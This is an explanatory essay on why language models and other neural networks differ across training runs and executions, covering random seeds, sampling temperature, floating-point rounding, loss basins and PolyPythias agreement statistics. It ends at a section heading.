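# Why a newly started AI system can behave differently from run to run, and how far its early conduct can be predicted

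## What can differ when the same AI system is trained or started twice

A large language model is a computer program that produces text piece by piece. It is the core of chatbots such as ChatGPT and of newer systems that browse the web, write software or handle customers' refunds. Developers train the model on examples rather than writing rules for its behaviour, and the training produces a very long list of numbers that determine how it responds. Two systems trained the same way can still behave differently, and a single finished system can act differently when started twice on the same task. The causes arise at different stages, from the random numbers at the start of training to the files on a user's computer.

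### From random numbers to a finished model

Training adjusts a model's weights, which are numbers that set how strongly one unit in the network influences another. The weights start out random, as the news site Transformer explains in *Teaching AI to learn*, and these starting values are called the model's initialisation.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, describes how general-purpose AI systems are developed. After developers have collected and cleaned the data, they begin pre-training, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. During this stage, a language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to improve its predictions. Post-training then shapes how the model acts. In fine-tuning, developers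 train it further on examples they have chosen. In reinforcement learning, they reward some of the model's outputs and penalise others. They usually alternate between training and testing until they are satisfied with the results, and then build the model into a product. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that adds an interface, filters and web access to a model such as GPT-5.

A training run is one complete execution of a training recipe, and it yields one model. Chance can make two runs of the same recipe differ from the start. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) repeated the pre-training of small language models and changed only the seed, the number that fixes a computer's pseudo-random choices. The seed determined the model's initial weights and the order of the data. It also changed the content of the training sequences, because the software shuffled whole documents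 before packing them into sequences of 2,049 tokens, so each seed produced sequences that no other seed did. The algorithm adjusted the weights 143,000 times, each time on a batch of 1,024 sequences. Two runs with different seeds therefore started with different weights and trained on different batches from the first step. Reinforcement learning adds more chance, because developers can only reward outputs that the model happened to produce.

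*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites evidence that the choice of pre-training data greatly affects a system's propensities as well as its capabilities. A propensity is the probability that a given model shows a given behaviour in a given kind of situation. This evidence makes it hard to maintain that post-training determines all of a system's behaviour. But it concerns changes in what the data contain, and a new seed only rearranges the data, so how much a new seed matters remains open.

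### What happens when someone switches it on

An execution run is one start of an already trained model on a task or conversation. The computer loads the finished weights and supplies a context, and the model then produces tokens one by one. The context is all the input the model has for each token: the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, any retrieved documents, and the text produced so far.

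Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a single step with a toy customer-service system that has four possible next tokens. The model gives each candidate $i$ a raw score $z_i$, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $T$ is the temperature, which controls how randomly the program picks. In the toy example, the scores are 2.5 for looking up the order, 1.35 for escalating the case, 1.0 for asking a question and −1.0 for denying the request. At temperature 1, these become probabilities of about 64, 20, 14 and 2 percent. Halving the temperature raises the first option to 87 percent, and doubling it lowers that option to 45 percent. The program then draws a pseudo-random number between 0 and 1 and picks the token whose share of that interval contains the number. At temperature zero, it skips the draw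 and picks the most probable token. In both cases, it adds the token to the context and repeats the process. A real model has tens or hundreds of thousands of candidate tokens at each step.

One token can matter a good deal when the model is an agent, meaning that a surrounding program (the scaffold) runs it in a loop in which it uses tools and receives the results. If one run looks up the order and another escalates the case, they get back different results, and their contexts differ from then on.

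Starting or running a model does not change its weights, and neither does praising it in a chat, as Transformer points out. According to *Learning on the Job* (2026), a paper from The Memory Company, an agent that resolves a difficult request today "starts from zero" when the request returns tomorrow. The thousandth hour of use differs from the first only in what the context contains and what surrounds the model, unless the developer has replaced the weights in the meantime. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists further fine-tuning after release among the normal ways of updating a system, so a product can keep its name while the model inside it changes.

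Stored memory changes what a system starts with. According to Anthropic's documentation for its programming agent Claude Code, each session begins with a fresh context window, but before the user types anything, the window already contains instruction files, notes the model wrote in earlier sessions, the names of available tools and descriptions of its skills. Two colleagues who open the same project with the same model may therefore start it with different contexts because one of them keeps a private instruction file. The files guide the model but do not bind it, and Anthropic warns that when two instructions conflict, the model may pick one arbitrarily.

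Memory can change a model's behavior even when its weights are frozen. *Learning on the Job* gave two such models, Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 5, an external store of rules drawn from past episodes. Their success rates started level with those of the versions without memory and rose as the store filled. Judging by its name, the firm behind the paper may have an interest in that result, but the mechanism is simple. The rules enter the context, and a different context gives different probabilities. Behavior would be harder still to predict if the weights also kept changing during use. In IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*, IBM architect Gabe Goodhart says that a continuously learning model could behave differently for different users.

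### Three places where identical systems part

The same AI system can differ from run to run in its training, in the computation of its answers, or in its starting situation. Training twice with the same recipe can produce different weights. Even with the same weights and context, the system can produce different tokens, either because the program drew another random number or because its arithmetic came out slightly differently. The starting situation can also change while the weights stay the same, for example through a different memory file, database entry or time of day.

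People easily mistake differences in the starting situation for randomness in the model. When a user types the same request twice, the model may receive two different contexts. Fixing the seed does not prevent this because, as Hydari and Iqbal note, a seed cannot keep a web page unchanged.

A seed can make random sampling repeatable. Hydari and Iqbal argue that if two copies have the same weights, context, sampling program and pseudo-random generator state, and their arithmetic also agrees, they compute the same probabilities, draw the same number and choose the same token. Their contexts then still match, so every later token matches too. The argument is sound, but identical arithmetic is harder to achieve than it looks.

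### Why the order of addition matters

A computer stores most numbers with a limited number of digits and rounds after every addition, so the order of addition can change the sum. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits might have to add 1230, 4 and 4. If it works from the left, it gets 1234, rounds to 1230, adds the second 4 and rounds to 1230 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, then 1238, which it rounds to 1240.

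Some real formats are about as coarse as that. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) add 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 in bfloat16, a 16-bit format commonly used for language models. The next number above 1 that this format can hold is 1.0078125. If the two small numbers are added first, their sum of 0.0043 is just large enough for the total to round up to 1.0078125. If either is added to 1 first, the result rounds back to 1, and the same happens when the other is added. In the 32-bit format FP32, both orders give the same stored result. More digits don't eliminate the problem, though. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical article from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that adding eight numbers whose true sum is zero in 10,000 random orders gave 102 different totals, all of them tiny.

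A language model computes its scores through enormous numbers of such additions, which a chip divides among many units working in parallel, and how it divides them affects their order. One device will typically repeat its own result, according to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), but two types of chip may add in different orders. On a shared server, the order can also depend on how many other requests the machine is processing.

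The discrepancy is usually too small to change which token is most probable, but it can do so when two candidates are nearly tied. Yuan and colleagues show two answers to the same question, both generated at temperature zero, where the model picks the most probable token instead of sampling at random. At the word where the answers first differ, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent in one run. In the other, it gave "have" 46.65 percent and "know" 46.64 percent. The model then generated the rest of each answer from a different context.

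Training involves the same arithmetic, and *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024) reports that both training and use can be extremely sensitive to the order of addition. Thinking Machines notes that one common method for calculating the weight adjustments in training uses an operation in which this order depends on which part of the chip finishes first, while producing text needs no such operation. Two training runs with the same seed on the same machine can therefore still diverge.

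### Three targets of prediction

Someone who asks whether a system's behaviour is predictable may want any of three things, and they differ greatly in difficulty.

The most detailed prediction is of the exact words or sequence of actions that a particular run will produce. Matched conditions make an output repeatable, but that is not enough to predict it in advance. In general, the way to find out what the first run will produce is to run the system.

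Predicting the rate of a behaviour requires less information than predicting which runs will show it. The rate is the propensity defined above, and testers estimate it by running the model many times in one kind of situation and counting how often the behaviour occurs. A tester may have no idea which of 1,000 conversations will contain a false claim about refunds and still estimate quite well that about 20 will. Hydari and Iqbal recommend measuring deployed agents in this way, through success rates, failure modes and the variance across runs.

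The worst case over many uses is the most harmful thing a system will do at least once. It depends on how often the system behaves harmfully and how many times it is used. Suppose a harmful behaviour has a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring in each use, and that uses are independent and alike. A test of 1,000 trials has about a 90 percent chance of missing it, but over 100,000 uses it will almost certainly occur, about ten times on average. A developer can therefore correctly estimate that the rate is very low and still misjudge the worst case.

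### Variation within one model and between models

The rate and the worst case depend heavily on whether the question is about one finished model or a recipe that could yield many. Suppose a developer trains five models by one recipe. Four never show some unwanted behaviour, and the fifth shows it in 10 percent of trials, so the average propensity across the five is 2 percent.

Now pick one of the five at random, run one trial, and record 1 if the behaviour occurs and 0 if it does not. The variance of that record (the average squared distance from its mean) is 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196. Writing $p$ for a model's propensity, it splits into two parts:

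$$\text{total variance} = \underbrace{\text{average of } p(1-p)}_{\text{within models}} + \underbrace{\text{variance of } p}_{\text{between models}}$$

Only the fifth model contributes to the first part: 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09, which averages to 0.018 over five models. The second part is the average of the squared propensities minus the square of the average, or 0.002 − 0.0004 = 0.0016. Compare a second recipe whose five models all have a propensity of 0.02:

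| | First recipe | Second recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Propensities | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.10 | 0.02 in all five |
| Variance of a single trial | 0.0196 | 0.0196 |
| Within models | 0.018 | 0.0196 |
| Between models | 0.0016 | 0 |

Under both recipes, one trial on a randomly chosen model has a 2 percent chance of trouble, so telling the recipes apart takes several trials on each of several models.

Repeated trials on one model don't measure the variation between models. If a tester runs $n$ trials on one model from the first recipe and uses the result to estimate the recipe's average, the variance of the estimate is 0.0016 + 0.018/$n$. The first term comes from variation between models, and only the second shrinks with more trials. With 1,000 trials the second term is close to zero, but the first still corresponds to a typical error of 0.04, twice the average that the tester is trying to estimate. Four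 times out of five, the tester will have a model with a propensity of zero, see no bad behaviour in any number of trials, and underestimate the recipe's average, even though the result is accurate for that model.

Between-model variation is a problem when a developer needs to predict the behavior of a model that has not been trained yet. A clean record for its predecessor or its sibling does not remove that uncertainty. Once a model is trained, its propensity is fixed, and the developer can estimate it by testing that model repeatedly in the right situations. Every copy of the model has the same weights, so if the fifth model ships, every user gets the 10 percent version.

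van der Wal and colleagues warn that conclusions from single training runs may mislead, and they trained nine additional models at each of five sizes to measure the spread. Their largest had 410 million weights, a limit they put down to computing costs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, and few developers are likely to pay that five times over to learn how much the results differ.

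## How small differences grow or fade during training

Chance differences in the initial weights and the data order can matter more or less for the finished models, depending on whether training preserves, shrinks or enlarges them. Models with one or two weights are enough to show how each of these happens. In a real network, all three can happen at once in different parts, so we can't tell from theory alone which effect dominates.

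### A weight that training never touches

Consider a model that multiplies two input numbers by two weights and adds the results:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$$

Suppose the training data contain a single example, the input (1, 0) with the target answer 1. Training scores the model with a loss, a number that is larger the worse the answers are. Half the squared error will do here. At each step the algorithm computes the gradient, which is the slope of the loss for every weight, and moves each weight a little way downhill. In this case the slopes are

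$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_1} = (w_1 - 1)\cdot 1, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_2} = (w_1 - 1)\cdot 0 = 0$$

The first weight moves to 1, but the second never moves because its input was zero in the only example. If the second weight started at 0.8 in one run and at −0.3 in another, both models end up fitting the training data perfectly, but they answer 0.8 and −0.3 to the input (0, 1). Longer training doesn't remove this difference. A tester who only tries (1, 0) will conclude that the two models are the same.

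Few weights in a large network are this idle, since each one affects the outputs for many inputs. But the data can still leave a combination of weights undetermined. If the only example were the input (1, 1) with target 1, both weights would have the same gradient at every step, so they would change by the same amount. Their sum would end at 1, but their difference would keep its initial value.

Many recipes therefore include weight decay, a steady shrinking of all weights. (Its usual purpose is to keep weights small, and the loss of the initial values is a side effect.) Suppose each step takes away a thousandth of every weight. After $n$ steps the second weight in the first example is

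$$w_2(n) = 0.999^n \, w_2(0)$$

After 1,000 steps, 37 percent of the second weight's initial value remains, and after 5,000 steps, less than 1 percent. By then, the runs that started at 0.8 and −0.3 output 0.005 and −0.002 for the input (0, 1). Weight decay also shrinks the first weight, but training on the example counteracts this. If each step also moves that weight a tenth of the way towards the target, it settles at about 0.99.

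Both runs now give zero for (0, 1) because of the training recipe, though nothing in the data makes zero the right answer. A third run with the same recipe would give zero too. Such agreement makes the next model easier to predict but no more likely to be correct.

### Interchangeable neurons

A common kind of neuron adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive, and zero otherwise. If two such neurons in the same layer start with the same incoming and outgoing weights, they have identical gradients, so every training step changes them by the same amount and they remain duplicates. A whole layer that started this way could do no more than a single neuron. Random initial weights prevent this. A neuron that happens to respond slightly more strongly to one input has a different gradient from its neighbour, and the two can develop different functions.

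Chance determines which neuron ends up in which role, and often this doesn't affect the network's output. Suppose that in one trained network, neuron A passes on the first input, neuron B passes on the second, and the output is A minus B. In another, A passes on the second input, B passes on the first, and the output is B minus A. The two networks give the same answer to every input, although all their weights differ. A layer of ten neurons has 3,628,800 such arrangements. A large distance between two sets of weights is therefore poor evidence that the models behave differently.

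Averaging the two networks weight by weight makes each neuron respond to half of the first input plus half of the second. The outgoing weights of +1 and −1 average to zero, so the averaged network outputs zero whatever its input. Researchers often compare networks by averaging them, so this problem comes up again.

### When a small gap grows

The study of chaotic systems such as the weather has a standard account of how tiny differences become large ones, which goes by the name of sensitive dependence on initial conditions. Two copies of the system start a small distance $d$ apart, and after $t$ steps they are $d\,e^{rt}$ apart, where $r$ is the growth rate. The time until the gap reaches some size $D$ that matters is then

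$$t = \frac{\ln(D/d)}{r}$$

Training can make a small difference between two copies of a model grow. For a single weight, each training step multiplies the gap between the copies by $1 - \eta h$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps, and $h$ is the curvature of the loss at that point. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 0.1, as in a gentle valley, the factor is 0.99 and the gap shrinks. On a ridge with a curvature of −0.1, the factor is 1.01, so the gap grows by 1 percent a step, and two copies that start on either side of the top roll down opposite sides. An extremely steep valley can also drive copies apart, because each step overshoots the bottom and lands higher up the other wall. For whole networks, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, derive a bound of the same form, in which the gap can grow exponentially at a rate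 that depends on the curvature of the loss.

If this account held throughout training, better arithmetic would buy very little. With growth of 1 percent a step ($r$ = 0.01), the waiting times until the gap reaches 1 are as follows:

| Initial gap | Steps until the gap reaches 1 |
|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 691 |
| 10⁻⁷ (roughly the rounding error of 32-bit numbers) | 1,612 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 1,842 |
| 10⁻¹⁶ (roughly the rounding error of 64-bit numbers) | 3,684 |

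Each additional decimal digit of precision keeps the copies close for another 230 steps. Going from 32-bit to 64-bit numbers makes the initial gap a billion times smaller, but the copies stay close only 2.3 times as long. The small language models in the PolyPythias experiment trained for 143,000 steps, so at this rate neither format would have come near to keeping two copies close throughout training.

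But the formula assumes a constant growth rate, and in training the curvature changes with every step. It may be negative at first and positive later, in which case early differences would grow and later ones would fade.

### From one changed bit to a loss barrier

Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, trained two networks with every source of randomness held equal. The only difference was that in the second they changed the last binary digit of one 32-bit weight in the first layer, which is about the smallest change a computer allows. Changing that one bit produced about as much variation between finished models as the other sources of randomness did. They also calculated an amplification factor, the size of the change in the result divided by the size of the change in the initial weights, which was 18 million for the loss and 260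 million for accuracy.

This explains why very different sources of randomness lead to similar amounts of variation. Summers and Dinneen argue that any change to the weights sets off the same amplification, so it will cause at least as much variation as the single-bit change. A developer who fixes the seed but leaves the order of additions to chance should therefore expect nearly the full spread between training runs.

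The sensitivity does not last for the whole of training. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, had already looked for the point at which it ends. They trained an image classifier for some number of steps, made two copies, and trained both to the end with different data orders and different random alterations of the images. Then they moved in a straight line from one finished set of weights, $W_1$, to the other, $W_2$, and measured the error $\mathcal{E}$ of the blended network at 30 points along the way. The error barrier is the worst error on the line minus the average error at its two ends:

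$$\text{barrier} = \max_{\alpha}\ \mathcal{E}\big(\alpha W_1 + (1-\alpha) W_2\big) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathcal{E}(W_1) + \mathcal{E}(W_2)\big)$$

A loss barrier is defined the same way, using loss instead of error. Two networks with no barrier between them lie in the same basin, a region of weight space where the loss stays low. Frankle and colleagues treated a barrier below 2 percentage points as no barrier.

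Copies that split at the very start of training ended in different basins for every network except the smallest, a simple reader of handwritten digits. A network blended halfway between two such copies did no better than random guessing. Later splits gave lower barriers, and eventually none. For ResNet-20, a 20-layer classifier trained on small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset, the barrier disappeared if the copies shared the first 2,000 steps, or 3 percent of training. For two larger classifiers trained on the much bigger ImageNet dataset, it disappeared only if the copies shared the first 16 percent of training in one case and 20 percent in the other.

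Copies that are split late have less training time left in which to drift apart, so Frankle and colleagues tested whether this affected the barriers between them. On two of the networks, they gave the copies a full-length training run after the split, and the barriers were the same.

It is less clear how differently networks behave when a barrier separates them. ResNet-20 models from three different initialisations reached 91.7 percent accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, so a developer could have predicted the next model's accuracy closely without knowing its basin. The two networks with swapped neurons described above would also have a high barrier between them, but a user could not tell them apart.

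In *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) added a measure of distance based on the networks' answers. They counted the test images that two finished networks labeled differently, and divided by the number expected if the networks made mistakes independently. For example, with ten possible labels, two networks that each get 10 percent of images wrong would disagree on about 19 percent of images if their mistakes were independent. If they actually disagreed on 9.5 percent, the distance between them would be one half. The researchers found that their measures changed together over training, and that a chaotic phase of two to three epochs (passes through the training data) determined the final basin.

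Their results also suggest why nearby copies of a network separate less later in training. Early on, the way a network's outputs respond to changes in its weights shifts quickly. After 15 to 45 percent of the training time, Fort and colleagues could freeze that response, which makes the remaining training a linear problem, and still match the performance of full training. With the usual losses, a linear problem has no ridges that could send two nearby copies in different directions, so they don't move apart if the training steps are small enough. Real networks are only approximately linear at that stage, so this explanation is approximate too.

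### Altering one weight and changing nothing else

In both of these studies the copies went on receiving different batches after the split. That is what happens in ordinary training, but it mixes the network's own sensitivity with a constant supply of new randomness. Kwok and colleagues separated the two with what they call a spawn-and-perturb experiment:

1. They trained a network up to step $t$.
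2. They made a copy and altered its weights by a controlled amount.
3. They trained the original and the copy to the end on the same batches in the same order, with the same image alterations and with arithmetic that repeats exactly.
4. They compared the two finished networks.

The same procedure, run as a check with nothing altered, produced two identical networks. Repeatable training is therefore possible, at least for small networks under laboratory conditions.

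Most of the experiments used ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, with 25,000 training steps and a final accuracy of about 89 percent. The alterations pushed the weights either in the direction of an extra training step on a fresh batch or in a random direction. The standard range of pushes began at 0.01 percent of the size of the initial weights. The smallest alterations applied a push on that scale to only some of the weights, down to a single one out of about a million.

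They compared the finished networks by the distance between their weights, which is the square root of the summed squared differences. They also measured the loss barrier at 11 points on the line between the two networks, and measured it again after an algorithm had searched for the reordering of neurons that brought the networks closest together. The reordering is meant to undo swaps like the one between neurons A and B. Finally, they measured internal similarity by comparing the outputs of the last block of layers on 1,000 inputs, and expressed the match as an angle from 0 degrees for perfectly similar to 90 degrees for dissimilar.

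Changing one weight at the start put the two networks in different basins. Kwok and colleagues note that this change was much smaller than the noise from hardware whose arithmetic does not repeat exactly. So the rounding differences between two nominally identical training runs are easily large enough to matter if they occur early.

The alterations have to occur early. The same alterations made 0.5 percent of the way through training, after about 125 steps, produced much lower barriers. By the halfway point, only a very large alteration, a tenth of the size of the initial weights, still produced one. The 0.5 percent mark is much earlier than the 3 percent that Frankle and colleagues found for ResNet-20, but their copies were trained on different batches and so had a new chance to diverge at every step, whereas these copies were altered only once. Kwok and colleagues confirmed by direct comparison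 that the barriers from a single alteration are a lower limit on those from ordinary training noise.

At the start of training, the direction of the push hardly mattered. Later, random pushes affected networks less than pushes in the direction of a training step. The early sensitivity therefore seems to come from the untrained network itself rather than from an unlucky direction.

Reordering the neurons did not lower the barriers. That counts against the harmless explanation that the two networks are the same model with its neurons shuffled, but doesn't refute it, since the best reordering is hard to find and the algorithm may have missed it. Two other results also count against that explanation. Earlier and larger pushes left the networks less alike internally. And when the researchers averaged the outputs of the original and the altered network, the pair was more accurate the less alike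 its members were. Averaging two copies of the same function would gain nothing, so these networks must have been making partly different mistakes.

Two networks with no barrier between them can still behave differently. Networks in the same basin still differed somewhat internally, which Kwok and colleagues attributed to different performance on individual examples. In this literature, "stable" means that two training runs reach the same region of weight space, but the two models could still give a user different answers.

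### What makes training less sensitive

Two changes to the recipe clearly lowered the barriers. One was to extend the warm-up, the opening phase in which the learning rate rises gradually to its full value, from the standard 2 percent of training to 20 percent. The other was to use a wider network with fewer layers. Together they helped more than either did alone, but alterations made at initialisation still caused barriers.

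The paper contradicts itself on some other settings. Its main text says that larger batches make training more stable and weight decay makes it less stable, but its appendix reports the opposite for both. Neither claim is reliable until someone repeats the comparison. The main text and appendix agree that Adam, a popular training algorithm that adjusts the step size for each weight separately, is less stable than plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses one learning rate for all weights.

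Contrary to the exponential formula, neither the distance between the weights nor the loss barrier grew exponentially over training. The curves for different initial pushes were so similar that the researchers averaged them into one. With a constant growth rate, a smaller push should have lagged visibly behind a larger one, by 230 steps for every factor of ten in the example above. There may be a burst of growth in the first few steps that is too brief to show up in curves drawn over all of training, but Kwok and colleagues don't claim to know the mechanism. The formula's practical lesson still holds. If anything, the formula overstates the delay from a smaller push, since in these experiments a smaller push seems to have produced no visible delay.

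### When training starts from a finished model

Pre-trained image classifiers are mostly past their chaotic phase by the time post-training begins, as one would expect. Kwok and colleagues trained a 50-layer network on CIFAR-100, which has 100 image classes, and then fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10. When fine-tuning started from late checkpoints, pushes of up to 1 percent of the initial weights produced barriers of 0.00. When they went from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 instead, the barriers reached at most 0.01.

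The weights still moved apart, even though each pair of networks stayed in a shared basin. In the first of these experiments, starting from the last checkpoint, a push of 0.001 percent early in fine-tuning left the two networks a distance of about 39 apart. A push a thousand times larger left them about 40 apart.

The results for language models were less consistent. The researchers fine-tuned checkpoints of MultiBERT, a language model from the generation before chatbots, on several text-classification tasks. On two of these, judging whether a passage answers a question and whether one sentence follows from another, the checkpoint with the most pre-training had the highest barriers. They also tested OLMo-1B, which has about a billion weights and generates text as chatbots do. They fine-tuned checkpoints from after 4 billion, 1.5 trillion and 3 trillion tokens of pre-training on a set of mathematics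 word problems, and again found that longer pre-training could make fine-tuning more sensitive. An image model given an extra round of training before the experiment had barriers about ten times higher than its counterpart without that round.

Kwok and colleagues speculate that a heavily trained model may fit its pre-training data so closely that it becomes brittle. Each fine-tuning result averages only two runs. Still, although pre-trained networks are generally far more stable than random ones, developers can't rely on more pre-training to make a language model less sensitive to small differences.

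The distance between models' weights may also be a less useful measure for language models than for image models. In these experiments, a greater distance mostly went with a higher barrier in the image models, but there was little or no such connection in the fine-tuned MultiBERT models.

### How long the initial weights leave a trace

Not everything about the initialisation shows in the finished model, even though training can amplify tiny early differences. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) varied the overall scale of the initial weights and measured how much of its influence survived.

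One study trained a nine-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 25 scales of initial weights, the largest 25 times the smallest. It combined each scale with five training algorithms and five batch sizes, and ran every combination with ten seeds, for a total of 6,250 models. For each pairing of algorithm and batch size, it averaged the test accuracy over the seeds at each scale, then subtracted the lowest average from the highest. A difference of zero means that the initial scale no longer affects average accuracy.

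Plain SGD with a low learning rate of 0.001 preserved much of the initial difference. With batches of 128 images, average accuracy fell from 85.0 percent at the smallest scale to 58.6 percent at the largest, a spread that Das and colleagues give as 26.5 percentage points. All of these networks classified at least 99.5 percent of the training images correctly, so, as with the two-weight model, near-perfect training scores concealed large differences outside the training data. Training for 5,000 epochs instead of 300 left the spread essentially unchanged, though that control used a single seed.

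Other recipes removed most of the effect or all of it:

| Recipe, with batches of 128 images | Spread in test accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| SGD, learning rate 0.001 | 26.5 |
| SGD, learning rate 0.01 | 23.8 |
| the same, with a weight penalty of 0.001 | 17.4 |
| the same, with a weight penalty of 0.005 | 0.9 |
| the same, with a weight penalty of 0.01 | 0.3 |
| Adam, learning rate 0.001 | 4.3 |
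| Standard well-tuned SGD recipe | 0.0 |

The weight penalty increases the loss when weights are large, and with plain SGD it works like weight decay. The standard recipe combines a learning rate of 0.1 with momentum (each step carries over part of the previous one), weight decay and random changes to the images. It reached 94.2 percent accuracy from both the smallest and the largest scale, the only two the researchers tried with it. Some of the intermediate rows come from a single seed, so small differences between them mean little, but the drop from 17.4 to 0.9 is far too large to be explained by the choice of seed.

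To explain why low-rate SGD preserves the initial scale, Das and colleagues turn to a model even simpler than a two-input one. It multiplies its input by two weights in succession, so that its output is $abx$. Call the slope of the loss with respect to the product $g$. If training takes infinitely small steps, the weights change at the rates

$$\frac{da}{dt} = -g\,b, \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = -g\,a$$

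The squares $a^2$ and $b^2$ then both change at the rate $-2gab$, so the difference $a^2 - b^2$ stays constant. Suppose the right value for the product is 1. Training from $a = 1$, $b = 6$ keeps the difference at −35 and ends with squared weights that add up to about 35. From a balanced start, the total is 2. Both models compute the same function, but their final weights differ because their starting weights did.

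Three things can break this conservation, at different speeds. Weight decay of strength $\lambda$ shrinks the difference by the factor $e^{-2\lambda t}$. Real training steps have a finite size, which also changes the difference, but only in proportion to the square of the learning rate, a factor of one millionth at a rate of 0.001. Adam gives the two weights different step sizes, so the changes in $a^2$ and $b^2$ no longer match, and the difference can change in proportion to the learning rate.

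For each mechanism Das and colleagues define a clock that adds up its strength over training. With a constant learning rate $\eta$, $K$ steps and batches of $b$ examples (here $b$ is no longer a weight), the clocks are

$$T_{\text{SGD}} = \frac{K\eta^2}{b}, \qquad T_{\text{decay}} = K\eta\lambda, \qquad T_{\text{Adam}} = K\eta$$

Low-rate SGD with batches of 128 reaches 0.0007 on its clock after 300 epochs and only 0.012 after 5,000, which explains why training for longer did not help. The decay clock reads 0.94 for the penalty of 0.001 and 4.7 for the penalty of 0.005. These readings are close to those in the weight decay example above, where a shrinkage of 0.001 a step gives 1 after 1,000 steps and 5 after 5,000. A weight unaffected by the data would keep 39 percent of its initial value at 0.94 and about 1 percent at 4.7. The measured spread fell from 23.8 points without a penalty to 17.4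 with the smaller penalty and 0.9 with the larger, so the simple model predicts the order correctly but not the exact proportions. Das and colleagues offer the clocks as an organising principle and say they have no theorem for networks like the ones they trained.

Adam looks bad in one of these studies and good in the other, but the results don't contradict each other. Kwok and colleagues compared individual pairs of networks, while Das and colleagues averaged over ten seeds before comparing anything, which removes much of the variation between individual runs. Two runs with the same initial weight scale can still end up in different basins, even under a training recipe that removes all trace of that scale.

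The standard recipe also shows luck surviving in the second way. With batches of only 16 images, average accuracy still depended little on the initial scale, but at the smallest scale the ten seeds had a standard deviation of 6.4 percentage points, compared with 0.1 for batches of 128. Some of the runs had nearly broken down in the first epoch, with a loss above 50 where others had about 15, and they did not fully recover within 200 epochs. Das and colleagues regard this as a fault in the recipe that a warm-up phase could fix, and they may well be right. Even so, anyone trying to predict the next model's accuracy under this recipe would face a difference of several points that depended on the seed.

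### From image labels to a language model's conduct

None of these experiments measured conduct, meaning what a chatbot refuses, invents or does with its tools. The image classifiers choose one label from a short list. Kwok and colleagues came closest to a modern chatbot with OLMo-1B, but they reported the loss barrier after fine-tuning on mathematics problems. Two language models might refuse the same requests despite a barrier between them, or differ on an important request despite being in the same basin.

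The timing does not carry over to language models either. Even among the image classifiers of Frankle and colleagues, data order stopped affecting the basin anywhere from 1.5 to 20 percent of the way through training, and this happened later on the larger dataset. Nobody can predict from these results when the same point comes for a language model trained on trillions of tokens, or whether one point would cover all of its behaviours.

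The forgetting-time study has a narrower limitation. It deliberately varied the scale of the initial weights over a wide range, whereas a developer who repeats a training run keeps the scale and changes the seed. Its results of 26.5 and 0.0 points therefore don't show how much two runs of a commercial recipe would differ, or that they would agree. Das and colleagues list the pre-training and fine-tuning of large language models among the most pressing extensions of their work.

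The two-weight model at least suggests where to look for differences between training runs. Its two versions matched on the input that training covered and differed on the one it didn't. If language models are similar, two training runs could earn the same average scores but behave differently in unusual situations, where developers have few tests and could miss a rare harmful behaviour. Testing this requires groups of language models trained with the same recipe.

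## How far models trained repeatedly by the same recipe agree

PolyPythias provides ten small language models at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Models of the same size differ only in their seed. They usually earn similar scores on standard tests, but they give different answers to many of the same questions. Two of the fifty training runs went badly wrong. Other researchers have since trained hundreds of tiny models per recipe and found abilities that some runs acquire almost completely and others not at all.

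### Similar scores from different answers

van der Wal and colleagues tested the models on eight sets of questions, most of them multiple choice. Larger models generally did better, and models of the same size mostly scored close together. On four of the eight sets, though, every model did about as well as random guessing. Ten guessers also earn similar averages, so only the other four sets are evidence that training reliably reproduces an ability.

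To compare individual answers they used Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of questions on which two models choose the same answer, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If each model picks each of four options equally often, $p_e$ is 0.25.

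Each model's kappa with the seed-0 model of the same size ended at about 0.5. In the four-option example, a kappa of 0.5 means the two models choose the same answer on 62.5 percent of the questions.

Agreement had been higher early in training. It peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000 of 143,000, when the models had barely begun to give non-random answers, and fell to 0.5 by about step 10,000. The researchers suspect that the early models agreed because they shared the same wrong default answer. Each model's agreement with its own final version kept rising until the end of training. So later in training each model settled on its answers, but those answers came no closer to the other models' answers.

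A kappa of 0.5 doesn't apply to every model and test. Two models that each get 95 percent of the answers right must agree on at least 90 percent of the questions, whatever their seeds. The PolyPythias models were weak enough to disagree often, but much stronger models can do so only on questions that are hard for them.

### How much of the spread is noise in the test

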